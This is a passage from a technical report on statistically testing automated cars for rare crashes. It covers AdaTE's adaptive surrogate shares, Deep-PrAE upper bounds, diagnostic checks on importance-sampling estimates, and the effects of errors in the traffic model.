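where $N(s,u)$ counts how often training has tried the manoeuvre in that state and $N(s)$ adds up these counts over all manoeuvres. If the surrogates predict a 50% chance of a crash after hard braking and the table has learned 10%, the gap is 0.8. If they predict 10% for a cut-in and the table agrees, the gap is zero. At equal natural probabilities and equal counts, the policy chooses hard braking. The second term brings it back to manoeuvres that it has rarely tried, and the factor $P(u\mid s)$ favours manoeuvres that human drivers actually make. Unlike D2RL's behaviour policy, this one changes during training, as the table fills up.

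The table shows the number of tests needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3, averaged over 100 reshufflings of the recorded results. It lists the shares in the order normal, aggressive, cautious.

| Car under test | Plain simulation | Equal shares | Adapted shares | Reduction from adapting | Final shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent driver model | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million | 38% | 95%, 3%, 2% |
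| Same formula, recalibrated | 70.1 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million | 22% | 82%, 16%, 2% |
| Driver trained with PPO | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million | 36% | 65%, 2%, 33% |

Finding the shares took 35,000 to 49,000 tests, at most about 3% of the tests that followed. The estimates agreed with those from equal shares for all three cars. The savings are modest compared with the roughly tenfold reduction from control variates in the 2022 overtaking experiment. Two of the three cars are also easy cases, because the normal surrogate is identical to the first and uses the same formula as the second. Only the third, the PPO-trained driver, resembles a car whose behaviour no formula describes.

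AdaTE still depends on what the surrogates cover. Its convergence proof assumes that wherever the real car is in danger, at least one surrogate is too. Training episodes start only in states that are critical according to at least one surrogate, and the algorithm updates the table only there. A type 3 crash that all three surrogates would avoid therefore never enters the table, so the gap-seeking policy has no data to guide it toward that crash.

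The policy can find an unexpected crash in a state that is critical for another reason. Every surrogate's prediction for that manoeuvre is then zero, so the combined prediction is zero for any choice of shares, and the gap is infinite. The test traffic would still not provoke the crash, but the table would contain a valuable warning, and engineers could add a surrogate that crashes in the same way.

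Adapting can also weaken the protection that several surrogates provide. A manoeuvre that only the cautious surrogate recognizes keeps a third of its probability under equal shares, but only a fiftieth if that surrogate's share falls to 2%. A crash that needs two such manoeuvres then becomes about 280 times rarer than under equal shares. This is harmless if the table is accurate for the car, but a minimum share for each surrogate would be a simple precaution.

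### Reporting an upper bound instead of an estimate

Surrogates and learned samplers share a basic weakness, which is that their estimates count untested situations as safe. Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), which Arief and colleagues proposed together with the missed-region theorem, instead counts a situation as a possible failure until tests have shown it to be safe, and reports an upper bound on the failure probability.

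To draw conclusions about situations that nobody has tested, the method assumes orthogonal monotonicity. This means that if a situation causes a failure, any situation that is at least as extreme in every variable does too. Suppose a vehicle ahead brakes twice, at 3 and then at 4 metres per second squared, and the car under test copes. Under the assumption, it also copes with every pair in which neither value is higher. Each safe test $x_i$ therefore proves that a whole box of milder situations is safe, and the bound is

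$$\mu\le P\left(x\notin\bigcup_i\{x:0\le x\le x_i\}\right).$$

The method works in two stages:

1. Run tests with any sampler that produces enough failures, even one that neglects some kinds, and label each result as safe or failed. Train a neural network to separate the two classes, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the proven boxes.
2. Find the most likely point in each part of the remaining region, which contains all the failures. Draw new samples around all of these points, called dominating points, and estimate the region's probability by importance sampling.

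The network smooths the boundary, because the boxes alone have so many corners that the second stage would need thousands of dominating points. Because the learned region has a known shape, an optimizer can search it for every dominating point, which is impossible for the unknown failure region of a black-box car.

The bell-curve example from the missed-region theorem shows the difference. The event is a value above 4 or below $-4$, which has probability $6.33 \times 10^{-5}$, and the assumption applies separately on each side of zero. If all safe tests lie between 0 and 3.9, the whole negative side counts as a possible failure and the bound is just over 0.5. This bound is useless as an estimate, but it shows that half of the space is unexplored. Importance sampling with draws around $+4$ gives $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ with a small estimated error. Once safe tests also reach down to $-3.9$,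 the bound falls to $9.6 \times 10^{-5}$, about 1.5 times the true probability.

In the driving experiment, a car controlled by the intelligent driver model follows a human-driven vehicle for 60 seconds. The lead vehicle changes its throttle at random every four seconds, which gives 15 random variables, and a crash occurs if the distance between the vehicles falls below zero. The researchers varied the car's maximum braking from 2 to 4 metres per second squared to make crashes rarer. Each method used 10,000 samples, and plain simulation produced no crashes.

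At the weakest braking, Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points, while the boxes alone needed 5,644. Arief and colleagues write that 1,000 simulation runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate is below $10^{-8}$, whereas plain simulation would take 3.7 months. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve and a splitting method both gave stable estimates, but these were lower than those from two more flexible samplers, which suggests that the simpler methods missed some crashes.

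The true crash rate in the driving experiment is unknown, so nobody can check that the upper bound lies above it. The longer paper by Arief and colleagues provides better evidence from test problems with known answers. In a two-dimensional problem, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave an estimate about 50% too low while reporting a relative error below 5%. The Deep-PrAE bounds were valid in that problem. For a random walk, the upper bounds were valid and at most 2.5 times the true probability.

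The method would be hard to apply to D2RL's highway traffic. Its guarantee depends on monotonicity, which Arief and colleagues checked in the driving experiment by plotting pairs of the first five variables with the others held constant. The plots looked monotone, but they show only a small part of a 15-dimensional space. In dense traffic the assumption often fails. A vehicle that accelerates gently may box the car in, when accelerating harder would have taken it past the car and left a gap. Monotonicity also requires actions that can be ordered, and lane changes to the left and right have no order.

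The number of variables is an equally serious obstacle. In the theoretical analysis, the margin between the proven boxes and the true boundary shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ tests and $d$ variables. With 15 variables, halving this margin takes about 33,000 times as many tests. The overtaking scenario has more than 1,400 variables, so the method's upper bound would probably stay close to 1.

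### Checks on the two-crash example

Testers of complex traffic must still rely on estimates, so they need ways to detect bad ones. Arief and colleagues warn that standard diagnostic checks can miss the error. The table applies several checks to the drifted agent, whose estimate after 10,000 tests is $6 \times 10^{-6}$, while the true rate is $10^{-5}$. This example leaves out Type 3 crashes for now.

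| Check | Typical result | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval of the report | Half-width of 2.5% | No |
| Effective sample size of the crashes | 3,000 out of 3,000 | No |
| Ten repeated series with the same agent | Ten reports near $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | No |
| Crash rate from 10,000 behaviour-policy episodes | $10^{-5}$ with a standard error of 7% | Yes |
| Comparison by crash type with the same episodes | Type 1 agrees, type 2 is missing | Yes |
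| 10,000 episodes of ordinary traffic | No crash | No |
| 3 million episodes of ordinary traffic | 30 crashes instead of 18 | Usually |

**Recomputing the rate from the behaviour policy's episodes.** A batch of 10,000 episodes from the fixed behaviour policy contains about 100 crashes of each type. Their weights are 0.0006 and 0.0004, so the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{100\times0.0006+100\times0.0004}{10{,}000}=10^{-5}.$$

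The variance of one episode is $5.2\times10^{-9}-10^{-10}=5.1\times10^{-9}$, which gives a standard error of $7.1\times10^{-7}$, or 7% of the crash rate. The drifted agent's reported crash rate is more than five standard errors lower. The check takes almost no extra computation because off-policy training has already produced these data and their weights. Engineers can also combine all the batches, because the policy never changes. A million episodes would reduce the standard error to 0.7%. Engineers must include the episodes that dense training discarded, because the crash rate refers to all episodes.

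Engineers can also compare the two estimates of the target policy's $J$. The unclipped rewards from the behaviour policy's data give roughly the true value, while the agent's own tests usually give one that is far too low. This comparison can expose a badly spread policy even if the crashes it misses contribute too little to the crash rate to change that rate's estimate noticeably.

Both comparisons can find only crashes that the behaviour policy produces. If a type 2 crash needs two dangerous manoeuvres, more than a third of batches contain none. In those batches, the recomputed rate is about $6\times10^{-6}$, which seems to confirm the wrong report. A million episodes would reduce the standard error to 4%.

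The check is impractical on a test track. In a series as short as those with the physical car, the behaviour policy in this example would cause only two or three crashes, too few for a useful estimate. Engineers would have to run the check in a simulation of the track and the car.

**Effective sample size.** This number converts $n$ unequal weights into an equivalent number of equal ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

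Effective sample size detects heavy weights only after crashes that carry them have been sampled. The drifted agent's 3,000 crashes all have the same weight, so their effective size is 3,000, the highest possible. The behaviour policy's 200 crashes have an effective size of 192, which looks worse even though the policy's estimate is right. If the drifted agent's series includes a type 2 crash, its effective size drops to 1.03.

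Including episodes without a crash in the effective size calculation can help. In an earlier example, a policy with $\varepsilon=0.999$ suppressed ordinary manoeuvres. Its 10,000 tests contain about 5,000 crashes with equal weights and about ten ordinary manoeuvres with weights near 1,000. The effective size of all 10,000 tests is about ten, which shows how rarely the agent lets traffic behave normally. In the two-crash example, the same calculation gives 7,000, which does not reveal the problem. The calculation can also give a false alarm with a nearly ideal policy, which crashes in almost every test and gives the few remaining tests enormous weights.

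Repeating the tests with the same agent misses the same crashes, but agents trained from different random starting points may drift toward different types of crash. Suppose one drifts to type 1 and gives an estimate of $6\times10^{-6}$, and another drifts to type 2 and gives $4\times10^{-6}$. Both intervals are narrow and they don't overlap, which reveals a problem. Averaging the estimates would give $5\times10^{-6}$, which is less accurate than the first estimate alone. If each agent causes its type of crash in 30% of tests, and testers instead pool the tests and calculate every weight from the average of the two policies' probabilities, the estimate is $10^{-5}$. However, if one type is easier to provoke, all the agents may drift toward it and give similar estimates that miss the other type.

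**Counts by crash type.** A lack of type 2 crashes is noticeable only when there is an expected rate to compare against. The behaviour policy's episodes provide one, a weighted rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ with a standard error of 10%. The crash categories also have to be fine enough. A collision after a close cut-in and one after hard braking could both count as rear-end crashes, and the comparison would then show only that the rear-end total is too low. Recording which vehicle made which dangerous manoeuvres would separate them.

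A short run of ordinary traffic can expose only large errors in a crash rate estimated with an adversarial agent. If the estimate were $10^{-7}$ and the true rate $10^{-5}$, 300,000 ordinary episodes would contain at least one crash with 95% probability, compared with 3% if the estimate were right. Distinguishing $6\times10^{-6}$ from $10^{-5}$ takes about three million episodes, and even then the test succeeds only about four times out of five. Plain simulation needs the same number of episodes to estimate the rate to a relative half-width of 0.3, so using the adversarial agent would not have reduced the number of episodes needed.

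Unlike the other checks, testing in ordinary traffic doesn't depend on a surrogate model. Three million episodes would contain about six type 3 crashes. Engineers can find the same crashes with less computation by searching the episodes that D2RL discards. It discards every episode without a critical state, even one that ends in a crash, and any such crash is direct evidence of a gap in the criticality measure. In the 400-metre, two-lane setting, D2RL keeps 4.3% of episodes, so it simulates about 230,000 to fill a batch of 10,000. A type 3 crash would occur about once every two batches.

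### Errors in the traffic model

All of these checks, including the run of ordinary traffic, compare simulations that use the same naturalistic distribution $P$. If $P$ is wrong, the simulations can agree on the wrong crash rate. Suppose real drivers brake hard twice as often as they do under $P$, so that the true probability of a type 2 crash is $8\times10^{-6}$. The true crash rate is then $1.4\times10^{-5}$, but a good off-policy agent, the behaviour policy and plain simulation all give $10^{-5}$. If a crash needs two manoeuvres and $P$ halves the probability of each, the estimated rate of that crash is a quarter of the true rate.

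The measured crash rate depends on the driver model. The default drivers in SUMO, the open-source traffic simulator used in the D2RL experiments, are designed never to crash, so Feng and colleagues replaced them with models based on recorded driving. To keep the number of tests manageable on the two test tracks, they used simpler models, which were randomized versions of standard car-following and lane-changing formulas. The track results therefore measure the car's crash rate among those simplified drivers, which may differ from its rate on real roads.

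Reweighting does make such an error easy to correct once better driving data are available. The car reacts to the manoeuvres in an episode, whatever their natural probability, so the recorded tests remain valid and only the numerator of each weight changes. In this example, the weight of a type 2 crash under the behaviour policy rises from 0.0004 to 0.0008, and the same 10,000 episodes give an estimate of $1.4\times10^{-5}$ without new simulations. The correction can't help the drifted agent's series, which contains no type 2 crash to reweight.
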